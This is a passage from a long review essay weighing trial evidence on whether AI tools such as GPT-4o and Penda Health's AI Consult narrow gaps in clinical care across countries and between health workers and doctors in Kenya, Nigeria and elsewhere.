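| Management | 27.3% | 15.7% | 12.3% |

Kenyan doctors caught up with Dutch ones mainly in diagnosis and management. In information gathering, which includes choosing tests, the Dutch gained about as much as the Indonesians. Gains in management from GPT-4o were also smaller in the more demanding cases, by 14.1 points in Indonesia and 12.1 in Kenya. The reduction in Indonesia is nearly as large as the average gain there. Clinicians most want a specialist for hard cases.

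Kenyan doctors' scores drew closer together with GPT-4o, while Indonesian doctors' scores spread further apart. A tool can therefore bring the average Indonesian doctor closer to the Dutch level and still leave patients there more dependent on which doctor they see. Some doctors without GPT-4o outscored some who had it. Doctors who used GPT-4o more gained more, but the amount of use was not randomly assigned, so the heavier users may simply have been more conscientious.

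Doctors in the comparison group could use neither GPT-4o nor any other online resource, according to the trial's registry entry, Maastricht University's *The Big Unknown*. Doctors can normally look up a dose or a guideline, so the trial compares GPT-4o with memory. Any decent reference would probably have produced some of the gain, and possibly more of it in Kenya than in the Netherlands. The scoring also favors the long lists that LLMs tend to write, because it adds up the checklist items in an answer with no stated deduction for unnecessary tests or drugs.

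The trial admitted only doctors with training in internal or family medicine, and Maastricht University lists a university hospital in Nairobi as the Kenyan site. The Kenyan participants were therefore not the country's least trained clinicians, and the results may not hold for a clinical officer working alone.

### Why Pakistani doctors gained and American ones did not

A trial in Pakistan found a much larger effect. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 doctors took a course on LLMs and were then randomly assigned to use conventional references with or without an LLM. They had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes. The 58 who finished averaged 71.4 percent with the LLM and 42.6 percent without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2). Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case. According to LUMS, the Lahore university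 whose researchers led the trial, the model was GPT-4o and the 20-hour course covered how to recognise the AI's mistakes. The trial has since appeared in *Nature Health*.

A year earlier, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) had found almost no benefit from GPT-4, the model that preceded GPT-4o. The study tested 50 US doctors, with or without GPT-4, on cases adapted from real patients. For each case, the doctors listed their three most likely diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and the usual references, and 74 percent with the references alone. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

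Training, the model or the doctors' starting level could explain why one trial found a large gain and the other none. The Pakistani researchers stress training, but both of their groups took the course, so their trial measures only what an LLM adds for trained doctors. Researchers would have to assign the course at random to learn what the training adds. In Goh and colleagues' trial, doctors who already used the LLM more than once a month gained 5 points and the rest gained nothing, but this is only a hint about the effect of training, because the interval for the 5-point gain runs from −7 to 16.

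The choice of model probably explains little of the difference in results. GPT-4o is newer, but GPT-4 alone scored far above the US doctors on the same cases, so those doctors had good advice available and made little use of it.

Starting level matters more, since a doctor who scores 74 percent has less to gain than one who scores 43, but it cannot explain the whole difference. In Pakistan, the LLM alone scored 11.5 points above the doctors who used it. If we treat its solo score as the most they could have reached, they gained 27.5 of about 39 available points, or 70 percent. The US doctors gained 2 of 16, about an eighth. The course may have taught the Pakistani doctors to use more of what the model offered, or they may have trusted LLMs more by 2025. A doctor who is unsure of a case also has less reason to defend a first guess. Goh and colleagues suggested that the US doctors may have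 written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted a first impression. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the trial tested none of these explanations.

A 2026 follow-up, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, comes closest to separating them. Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US doctors Goh's vignettes and scored them the same way. The trial again used GPT-4, but with detailed instructions on how to work with a doctor. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Doctors averaged 85 percent when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82 percent when they answered first and then saw the AI's view, compared with 75 percent for answers given without AI.

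These doctors started from the same level as Goh's and took no 20-hour course, yet they gained 7 to 10 points. Redesigning the tool can evidently replace some training. The gain is still only a quarter to a third of the gain in Pakistan, and the lower starting level there probably explains much of the difference. However, the 75 percent appears to come from the second-opinion doctors' own first answers. If so, that group had a second look at each case as well as the AI's help.

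Everett and colleagues also found that the AI mostly removed very low scores, so the worst performances improved most. But the second-opinion arrangement had a flaw that could matter more for weaker clinicians. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. The AI's analysis seems to have been influenced by what the doctor had written. If a clinical officer starts with the wrong diagnosis, a second opinion that repeats it may be worse than none, because it makes the officer more confident in the mistake.

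### Junior and senior doctors

Comparisons within one profession avoid some of the differences between countries. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors at four levels of experience diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease, first alone and then with an LLM's suggestions. The blood specialists did significantly better than the others when working alone, but there was no significant difference between the levels once the doctors had the suggestions. With only seven doctors per level, though, the study could easily have missed a difference that would matter to patients.

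In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, a study of rare bone and joint diseases, senior doctors remained more accurate than mid-career doctors when both used an LLM. Mid-career doctors' accuracy rose from 42.2 to 68.8 percent with the LLM, and senior doctors' from 58.7 to 83.3 percent. The gap shrank slightly, from 16.5 percentage points to 14.5. But senior doctors' errors fell by a larger proportion, so mid-career doctors went from making 1.4 times as many errors as their seniors to nearly 1.9 times as many.

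### Light and dark skin

*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) measured both the gap between clinicians and the gap between patients. In the experiment, 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors from 39 countries diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. The 364 images covered 46 diseases, but most showed one of eight. For each image, doctors gave up to three possible diagnoses, then saw a suggestion from an image-reading AI, which they could accept or ignore.

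Without AI, dermatologists had the right diagnosis among the three they gave for 38 percent of images, and primary care doctors did for 19 percent. Both groups scored about four percentage points lower on images of dark skin. These scores are low partly because the doctors had one photograph, no patient to question and no list of options to choose from.

The AI picked the right disease 47 percent of the time and was about equally accurate across skin tones. On the eight main diseases, its suggestions raised the accuracy of dermatologists' first choice from 27 to 36 percent and primary care doctors' from 13 to 22 percent. Both groups gained nine points, so the gap stayed at 14 points, while the ratio of their accuracy rates fell from about 2.1 to 1.6.

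For primary care doctors, however, the suggestions widened the accuracy gap between light and dark skin by five percentage points, from about three to about eight. About a third of the images showed dark skin. These figures imply that primary care doctors' accuracy rose from roughly 14 to 25 percent on light skin and from 11 to 17 percent on dark skin, a gain about half as large. Groh and colleagues found no significant widening among dermatologists.

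An equally accurate tool thus produced unequal results, probably because of the judgement burden. Groh and colleagues suspect that generalists know less about what they can rule out on dark skin. The rash of Lyme disease, for example, is red or pink on light skin but may look brown, black or purple on darker skin. Before they saw any suggestion, primary care doctors who saw mostly white patients already did seven points worse on dark skin than on light. The study tested skin tone rather than income, but the same problem could arise with any group of patients a clinician has had little practice treating.

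Small design choices also had large effects. When Groh and colleagues reversed the order of the three buttons for accepting or ignoring a suggestion, the accuracy of first choices fell by 12 points among dermatologists and 7 among primary care doctors. The dermatologists' drop was larger than their gain from the AI.

### When the advice is wrong

Clinicians may score better on written cases with AI because they think better or because they copy its answers. Researchers can tell the two apart only if they also include wrong advice. In Groh and colleagues' experiment, doctors gave up a correct first choice for a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2 percent of cases. But when all three of their own diagnoses were wrong and the AI was wrong too, dermatologists adopted its suggestion as their first choice 10 percent of the time and primary care doctors 14 percent. Participants also learned the right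 answer after every image, which taught them when to trust the tool, but clinicians seldom get such quick feedback in practice.

The danger may be greater with LLMs, which give reasons in fluent prose. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors made 736 pairs of dermatology decisions, without and with an LLM's help. They did not know that some of its answers and citations were incorrect. The LLM raised their accuracy overall, but they relied on it even when it was wrong.

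Training does not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 doctors who had finished a 20-hour AI course like the one in the Pakistani trial. All could consult ChatGPT on six cases, but researchers had planted serious errors in its suggestions for a randomly chosen group. About 70 percent consulted it, and the doctors who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower.

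Zeng Dian, a former clinician who now does research at Tsinghua University's medical school, sees a similar risk in poorer regions. Zeng helped organise a survey of doctors in high-, middle- and low-resource areas around the world. *AI时代，一位前医生重新思考医疗公平* (Ma, 2026), an article in the China Youth Daily, reports Zeng's conclusion that AI can narrow the gap between the low- and high-resource groups. But doctors in low-resource areas mostly accepted its output passively, and it was unclear whether they understood the reasoning or whether the advice suited their patients. The article gives no figures from the survey, so readers cannot judge how large either effect was.

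If Zeng is right, the gap between clinicians narrows in vignette trials partly because some copy the AI. Copying still helps patients overall when the AI is usually right, but it harms those whose cases the AI gets wrong. In the Pakistani trial, doctors did better than the AI alone in 31 percent of cases, where copying its answers would have led to worse results. According to LUMS, these cases involved warning signs and context that the AI seems to have missed.

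### Questions from health workers

Patients in rural Africa often first consult community health workers, who have less training than clinical officers. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues asked 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts to record questions about typical patients in Kinyarwanda. Rwandan general practitioners and senior nurses answered the questions as if staffing an advice line, and five LLMs also answered them. Six senior doctors then rated the answers to 506 questions from 1 to 5 on eleven measures.

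The best models, Gemini-2-Flash and GPT-4o, averaged 4.49 and 4.48, and Gemini-2-Flash beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points. The four usable models scored only 0.15 points lower when answering in Kinyarwanda, but Meditron, an LLM built for medicine, produced unusable text. An answer from a general practitioner cost $5.43, while an answer from an LLM cost about a third of a cent.

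The ratings partly reflect a preference for long answers. General practitioners scored well on avoiding irrelevant content (4.02) but poorly on omitting important information (3.38), as one would expect of busy people writing short replies. The questions were also better than those in a typical phone call, because the health workers had attended a workshop on how to describe a case and nurses had rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 recordings for poor structure, missing information or bad sound. Nobody tested whether health workers would follow an LLM's answer.

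Supervision would be expensive. Rutunda and colleagues paid their senior doctors $9.17 for each answer they rated. Even at a tenth of that price, checking one question a day from each of Rwanda's 60,000 community health workers would cost more than $13 million a year.

Hart (2026), in *International Telemedicine Program*, compared AI with volunteer doctors at a US charity. The charity connects about 1,350 African clinicians with more than 100 American volunteers, who answer their questions in writing. Hart, a former volunteer, entered 50 old cases into OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, and recorded what each reply contained.

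| Element in the reply | OpenEvidence | Volunteer doctors |
|---|---|---|
| List of possible diagnoses | 82% | 24% |
| Next diagnostic steps | 100% | 84% |
| Immediate treatment | 100% | 58% |
| Warning signs | 52% | 8% |
| Follow-up concerns | 74% | 18% |

Strikingly few volunteers listed other possible causes, even though 34 of the 50 clinicians had asked for them. But Hart counted only whether an element was present, not whether it was correct or feasible in the clinic that had asked. Hart also left out cases too ambiguous to categorise. The result suggests that AI is good at covering everything, but it gives little evidence of whether patients would have done better with its advice.

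### From the page to the patient

Most of these experiments used models that companies have since replaced with much more capable ones. Goh's doctors used GPT-4 in late 2023, and the Pakistani and three-country trials used GPT-4o. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, July 2026) compared five LLMs with Kenyan clinicians, but it too tested older models such as GPT-4.1 and o3.

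Better models should increase how much weaker clinicians can gain. Groh and colleagues simulated this by replacing most of their AI's wrong answers with right ones, which brought its accuracy to 84 percent. Primary care doctors trailed unaided dermatologists by five points with the ordinary tool but beat them by four with the improved one. But a stronger model does not by itself make doctors follow its advice, and those in Goh's trial already had far better advice than they used.

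Newer models also do not make up for what vignettes leave out, starting with the work of taking a patient's history. In Goh's trial, the doctors received the patient's story, examination findings and laboratory results already collected. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) warns that tidy cases may also underrepresent conflicting findings and patients with several illnesses at once. Zeng attributes most misdiagnoses to patients who described their illness unclearly or doctors who did not ask for the key information, and thinks AI could serve as a safety net here. A vignette that already contains the information cannot test whether it would.

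Some studies come closer to practice. According to Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026), a model matched or exceeded senior doctors' diagnoses at the early decision points of emergency cases, working from the records exactly as staff had written them. Somebody still had to examine the patient and write those notes. In a study described by UNSW (2025), simulated patients consulted ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot, about chest pain or asthma. The bot diagnosed 77.3 percent correctly, better than Chinese primary care providers. It also ordered unnecessary laboratory tests in 91.9 percent of consultations and unsuitable drugs in 57.8 percent, and it treated older and wealthier patients more intensively.

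Unnecessary tests matter more where patients pay for them, and small clinics lack many useful tests. A doctor in Kenya who recommends an echocardiogram may earn the same checklist point as one in the Netherlands, but the Kenyan patient may have to travel for a day and pay a month's wages for it, or go without. Better advice about tests could therefore raise scores in both countries while improving care only in the Netherlands.

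Vignettes also assume that patients always take their tablets and come back. Real patients may feel better and stop the antibiotic, or feel worse and go to another clinic, and the clinician may never learn that the diagnosis was wrong. Agweyu and colleagues tested an LLM on real patients in Kenya and found no significant fall in treatment failure.

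## Trials in clinics in Kenya and Nigeria

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, most of them in low- and middle-income neighbourhoods. Its clinical officers see more than 1,000 patients a day. Since 2024 they have had AI Consult, the LLM tool that Agweyu and colleagues tested. Several groups of researchers have evaluated the tool, and their results depend a good deal on the method they used.

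### How AI Consult works

The officer types notes into the electronic record as usual. Whenever the officer finishes a field, such as the main complaint, the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, without the patient's name. It adds instructions that summarise Kenyan guidelines and Penda's own protocols. The LLM returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds. The patient does not see them. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, and the officer can open or ignore the alert. A red warning covers the screen until the officer acknowledges it, but the officer may then leave the plan unchanged.

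Clinical officer Vyonne Njeri described a useful warning in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. She then saw a yellow box with advice to check his heart because his pulse was fast, and when she listened, she heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds the advice helpful about half the time and rarely wrong.

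Penda reached this design after several attempts, described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). Officers had to press a button to consult the first version, and they did so in only about 60 percent of visits. When developers tried running the check as the patient left for the pharmacy, officers had often already explained the treatment and found it awkward to change. Red warnings about incomplete histories came so often that Penda loosened the threshold. The tool therefore lets some incomplete histories pass, although all its later advice depends on what the officer has asked and written down.

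### The first study

Korom and colleagues published the first large evaluation in July 2025. Some of them work at Penda and others at OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. In each of 15 clinics, Penda had randomly given half of the officers access to AI Consult. In all, 57 officers had access and 49 worked without it. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the figures for its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

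Officers with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 24) and 13 percent fewer treatment errors (7 to 18). The absolute reductions were about 5.5 percentage points for diagnosis and 7 for treatment. These figures imply that the panel found a treatment error in about 57 percent of visits without the tool and 50 percent with it.

Those figures come from the seven weeks after 1 March. In the month before, treatment errors fell by only 4 percent, which chance could explain. Officers with the tool were then leaving red warnings unresolved in 35 to 40 percent of visits, about as often as officers for whom the software ran silently. Penda responded with weekly coaching from enthusiastic colleagues in each clinic and showed officers how they ranked against one another. The share of visits with unresolved warnings fell to 20 percent, while it stayed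 at 40 percent in the comparison group. The published effect therefore reflects both the LLM and the management campaign, and a ministry that installed only the software might get the weaker result of the first month.

The tool also took up some of the scarce clinician time it was meant to extend. Officers with AI Consult spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a patient, compared with 13.0 minutes for the others, and most of the extra time went on visits with many warnings. If every visit ran that much longer, an officer would see about one fewer patient per hour. The later trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the increase may not be permanent.

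A bigger difficulty is that the raters saw only notes, and AI Consult prompts officers to write fuller ones. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. The largest improvement was in history taking, where errors fell by 32 percent. But a rater cannot tell an officer who never asked about chest pain from one who asked and didn't write it down, so some of that fall may reflect fuller notes rather than better questioning. Korom and colleagues also had two LLMs grade the notes, and these found that treatment errors fell by 19 and 22 percent, more than the doctors found. The researchers acknowledge that this may be because an LLM had already helped to shape the notes.

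Penda phoned the patients eight days after the visit. Of those seen by officers with the tool, 3.8 percent did not feel better, compared with 4.3 percent of the rest. Chance could easily produce that difference, and only about 39 percent of patients answered. OpenAI paid for the study and chose the doctors who rated the notes. TIME reported the fall in errors along with praise from a Harvard professor of biomedical informatics. Okumu (2026), who heads a surgical unit at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, warned in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* against celebrating too early.

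### The randomized trial

Agweyu and colleagues began enrolling patients in the same network four days after the first study ended. They enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed 9,347. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and six Kenyan family doctors then judged whether treatment had failed. Failure meant coming back with unresolved symptoms, going unexpectedly to a hospital or emergency service, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the research, and two authors hold stock options in Penda.

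Treatment failed slightly more often with AI (2.2 percent of patients) than without it (2.0 percent). After adjustment, the odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77), but the difference was not statistically significant. A made-up example with two clinics shows how adjustment can reverse the direction of a difference.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic X, with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
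| Clinic Y, with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics together | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool reduces failures in both clinics, but the combined figures make it look harmful because most of the patients with AI attend the clinic where failures are common anyway. This is called Simpson's paradox, and it could have happened in the trial because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The adjusted analysis accounts for differences between clinics. It also allows each officer a separate failure rate, so one busy officer with many failures is less likely to dominate the total.

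The adjusted figure is probably the better guide, but it is weak evidence of benefit. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. However, their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the 14 are not independent confirmations.

The best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Running the LLM cost about $0.04 per patient. If the best estimate is right, preventing one failure takes 200 consultations and about $8 of computing. That is very cheap, but the $8 leaves out the record system, training and coaching.

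Savings on antibiotics may have covered the tool's cost. Antibiotics cost $0.15 less per patient in the AI group after adjustment (0.04 to 0.25). Officers prescribed antibiotics for fever about as often in both groups, so those in the AI group may have chosen cheaper ones. Agweyu and colleagues compared antibiotic costs after seeing the main results, and also compared costs for other types of drug, which makes a chance finding more likely. If the saving is real, some of it goes to patients, who paid cash for about 44 percent of visits in Korom and colleagues' data.

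As in the first study, the notes improved. The six family doctors reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high with AI for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. However, Agweyu and colleagues found little sign of improvement when they counted particular actions. Officers with AI were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly, diagnose malnutrition in children or avoid needless malaria drugs. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7 percent of the adults checked, compared with 5.5 percent without AI, a difference that chance could explain.

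Two explanations fit this pattern. Care may have improved, but most patients would have recovered anyway. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, takes this view in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, pointing out that much of primary care deals with illnesses that go away on their own. Alternatively, the notes may have improved more than the care did. The Kenyan trial cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the doctors who rated the notes never met the patients.

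### A health worker and a doctor with the same patient

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied 21 community health extension workers at two private clinics in Kano, in northern Nigeria. Community health extension workers hold a three-year diploma and are often the only clinicians in rural clinics. The 21 workers saw 660 patients between January and May 2025.

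For each patient, the worker took a history, did an examination and wrote a care plan. An LLM, instructed to act as a supervising doctor and suggest only tests the clinic could do, commented on the plan, and the worker then wrote a revised one. Neither plan affected the patient's care. The patient then saw one of the clinic's doctors, who took a new history and treated them. After the results of the study's extra laboratory tests came back, the same doctor rated both of the worker's plans without knowing which was which.

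Every patient had both an assisted and an unassisted plan, so differences between patients could not distort the comparison. Because of a software fault, doctors always saw the unassisted plan first during the opening weeks. Abaluck and colleagues therefore dropped those patients from the doctors' ratings, leaving 450 patients.

After getting the LLM's advice, the workers changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients, their diagnoses for 41 percent and their tests for 33 percent. They reported that it had helped them give better care to 95 percent of patients. The doctors found an error in about 64 percent of the unassisted plans, and the LLM lowered this by only 0.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Korom and colleagues reported a 16 percent fall in diagnostic errors. A fall of that size in the Nigerian trial would have been about 10 points,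 which is well outside the margin of error.

The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 38 percent, and the share that lacked care instructions fell by 2.2 points, from 41 percent. But the number of tests that the doctors thought useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. Plans with the most serious expected harm may also have become rarer, though the evidence is weak and the difference could be chance. If it is real, the tool might be worth having for the few patients in danger, even though it does nothing for most.

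To get a measure that did not depend on anyone's opinion, Abaluck and colleagues offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with matching symptoms, whether or not a clinician had asked for them. The LLM led workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which saved money, and one that would have been positive. In that case, the LLM had advised confirming a positive test before treating, but the worker deleted the test and kept the drug. The LLM also led workers to add 27 anaemia tests and 15 urine tests, and one of each was positive. Overall, patients who had one of these three conditions were no more likely to get the right treatment for it.

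### Judging notes and judging patients

Abaluck and colleagues then gave the plans for 59 patients to academic doctors from a teaching hospital in Kano. These doctors had the clinic doctor's notes and the test results but had never met the patients. In all 59 cases, the clinic doctor had rated the unassisted plan poorly or had rated the two plans very differently, so the figures cover only difficult cases.

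| The same 59 patients | Academic doctors, from the notes | Clinic doctors, who had examined the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Change with the LLM | 16 points fewer | 4 points fewer (not significant) |
| Thought the assisted plan less harmful | 38% | 34% |
| Thought the unassisted plan less harmful | 13% | 41% |

The academic doctors strongly preferred the assisted plans, as the readers of notes in Kenya had. The clinic doctors were, if anything, slightly against them. If only the academic panel had judged the plans, the study would have looked like a clear success.

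Denniston's explanation, that patients mostly recover anyway, cannot account for this gap, because both panels judged plans, not recoveries. The simplest explanation is that a note leaves out whatever the health worker failed to notice. A plan can follow sensibly from the recorded symptoms and still be wrong for the patient, and only someone who has examined the patient can see that. An LLM works from the same note, so it can help make the plan consistent with the note but is badly placed to correct the note. Abaluck and colleagues tested part of this by giving the LLM the doctor's history and examination findings along with the health worker's plan. Its advice on tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that led away from the doctor's plan, so missing information was only part of the problem.

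The clinic doctors may also have been wrong. Abaluck and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM kept mentioning the condition, although its instructions treated it as a low priority. The academic doctors, who had four more years of training, gave the LLM credit for this. A clinic doctor may have thought that a patient who came in with a painful knee would not keep taking blood pressure tablets. Whether this was realistic or neglectful depends on what happened to those patients over the following years, which nobody has measured.

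The laboratory results are another reason not to treat the clinic doctor as the standard. Of 49 patients with anaemia, the doctors had ordered a test for only 4. The health workers ordered a test for 4 without help and for 5 with the LLM.

Patients are also imperfect judges of their care. Korom and colleagues found that 12.3 percent of patients who received only suitable medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9 percent of those who received unsuitable ones. People seem to feel looked after when they leave with a prescription. Treatment failure in the Kenyan trial included returning with unresolved symptoms, so an officer who rightly withheld an antibiotic could have scored worse on that part of the measure.

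### Do clinicians filter the advice?

Both tools rely on a person to keep the good suggestions and reject the bad ones. In Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues used a newer LLM, GPT-5, to sort the suggestions by whether they would bring the worker's plan closer to the doctor's. Workers received nearly four suggestions per patient. About 53 percent would have moved their plan closer to the doctor's, 35 percent would have moved it further away, and the rest would have done neither. Workers followed 37 percent of the suggestions that led towards the doctor's plan and 34 percent of those that led away from it. They ignored about two-thirds of the advice, but their choices had almost nothing to do with whether the doctor would have agreed.

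Penda's officers also made the opposite mistake, ignoring good advice or following only part of it. In the trial, the panel of family doctors reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92 percent of them safe and appropriate. Officers followed 19.5 percent of the warnings fully, 57.3 percent partly and 23.2 percent not at all. The panel judged the officer's response unjustified in 71.6 percent of cases. Since the panel had doubts about only 82 of the warnings, at least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses were to warnings it considered sound.

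An earlier review of Penda's records points to harm from following bad advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) had doctors examine 1,469 consultations from the summer of 2024, when officers still had the older version. The LLM had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of them, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the officer's final notes, though some may have repeated what the officer already intended. In 62 percent of all consultations, the officer changed nothing after reading the advice. The LLM also helped officers completely remove a risk from 118 consultations, so the benefits outnumbered the harms, though not by a comfortable margin. Penda's own quality team had audited 100 cases from the same version and found no unsafe advice.

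The judgement burden that Dang and Nguyen describe seems to be real in these clinics. The AI is officially supervised because a qualified person makes the decisions, but that person accepts bad advice almost as readily as good advice.

### Up to a doctor's level?

The Penda studies compare officers with other officers, so they cannot test whether these tools let a health worker perform like a doctor, as enthusiasts often hope. In Kano, where the doctor was in the next room, the LLM closed very little of the gap between workers and doctors. Workers ordered a malaria test for 54 percent of patients without the LLM and 50 percent with it, while doctors ordered one for 24 percent. For anaemia, the LLM moved workers further from the doctors. Workers tested 9 percent of patients without it and about 15 percent with it, while doctors tested 4.5 percent. With or without the LLM, the worker's plan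 lacked at least one of the doctor's diagnoses in roughly 73 percent of cases.

This contrasts sharply with the large gains on written cases, where nobody has to draw the facts out of a feverish child's tired mother.

The comparison was harsh in one respect, because the workers said that outside the study they would have referred 77 percent of these patients to a doctor, probably rightly in many cases. Nobody tested whether an LLM helps workers decide whom to refer, which may be a more useful role for it where doctors are scarce. Abaluck and colleagues also cite a large randomized trial in Nigeria in which sending one extra doctor to a public clinic improved the quality of care and patients' outcomes, and no trial has yet found comparable gains from an LLM.

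### Loss of skill

Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' own skills. They cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, conducted at several medical centres, on the risk that doctors who perform colonoscopies lose skill after working with AI. The study was observational, so other changes at those centres could have contributed to any loss of skill, and spotting a polyp on a screen differs from questioning a patient. Still, a clinical officer who relies on a yellow bell to supply the next question could similarly lose the habit of thinking of it.

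The data from Penda suggest the opposite, at least over eleven weeks. AI Consult's first response to a visit reflects the officer's work before any help. The share of visits that began with a red warning fell from 45 to 35 percent among officers who saw the warnings, and stayed between 45 and 50 percent among officers for whom the tool ran silently. Because the same software graded both groups, changes to its settings cannot explain the difference, and the officers who saw the warnings had evidently learned something. They may have learned medicine, or they may have learned to record what the tool checks for, such as a complete set of vital signs. Even the second would be an improvement, because a note with vital signs is better than one without.

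Korom and colleagues found that most officers got better at dealing with red warnings, but the 10% who left the most warnings unresolved got worse again towards the end and may have stopped paying attention. If these officers are also the weakest clinicians, the tool widens the gap between officers in the same clinic.

Neither team of researchers took the tool away to see how officers managed without it, which would have tested directly for skill loss. That test matters more in Nairobi than in Boston, because a clinic with an unreliable connection or a lapsed contract will eventually have to work without the tool.

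### Objections, and what a decisive trial would need

Supporters of these tools can fairly object that AI Consult, like most of the experiments with written cases, used a much weaker model than those now available. A better model would help most in Nigeria, where more than a third of the suggestions led away from the doctor's plan. It would help less in Kenya, where the panel already approved of 92 percent of the red warnings but officers fully followed fewer than one in five. A better model might write warnings that officers find more convincing, or ask for missing patient history at the right moment, but this hasn't been tested.

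Another objection is that Penda's care was already good. Penda audits its officers regularly, and an earlier rule-based system had raised their adherence to guidelines from about 40 percent, the national figure, to over 90 percent. That leaves fewer mistakes for a tool to catch, and Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool could help more in clinics with fewer resources. But it could also help less there, because Penda needed fast software, a quality team and weeks of coaching before its officers took much notice of the warnings, and a rural public clinic has none of these. Both clinics in Kano were also private, with a doctor always available at least by video or phone.

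Fourteen days of follow-up is long enough to see whether a chest infection has cleared, but treating high blood pressure prevents strokes years later. AI Consult did not lead officers to find more high blood pressure. If it had, there would be good reason to expect a benefit that the trial was too short to measure.

The most serious limitation is the shortage of events. Agweyu and colleagues planned for 9,000 patients on the assumption that AI would halve treatment failure, from 2 percent to 1. That was very optimistic for a tool that only offers advice. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many patients, so detecting a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 percent, close to their actual estimate, would take roughly 40,000. Hospital admissions and deaths are rarer still. Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the trial, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would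 take about 139,000 people.

Even a trial of 40,000 patients would be large enough to estimate only the average effect. Testing whether the poorer half of patients gained more than the richer half would take about four times as many patients, for the reason given earlier, and the researchers would have to record income. Agweyu and colleagues looked for differences by age, time of day, day of the week and type of illness, but not by how poor the patient was.

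A cheaper trial would measure a common outcome. Researchers could follow adults who arrive with high blood pressure and measure it again six months later, which would give a result for every patient instead of one in fifty. This would also settle the disagreement between the two panels in Kano over whether the LLM was right to keep mentioning high blood pressure. Assigning the tool to whole clinics instead of individual officers would stop officers without it from picking up its advice from colleagues, but would require more clinics. These should include public and rural clinics without a resident doctor, since the tool is supposed to help such places.

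An independent doctor should also examine a random sample of the patients on the same day, as in Kano, so that the researchers don't have to guess from the notes what the health worker missed. A third group of clinics could have a doctor on the telephone instead of an LLM, which would show how much of a doctor's help the software replaces and at what price. After a year, the researchers could switch the tool off for a month and count the errors.

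## Screening, referral and record-review programmes that report who benefited

AI Consult helps patients who are already seeing a clinician. Many poorer patients lose out earlier, because they never have the test, reach the specialist or hear that a scan needs repeating. AI can sometimes supply the missing step, and unlike the Kenyan trial, several programmes that use it this way have published results by income, ethnicity or insurance.

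### Eye tests in the diabetes clinic

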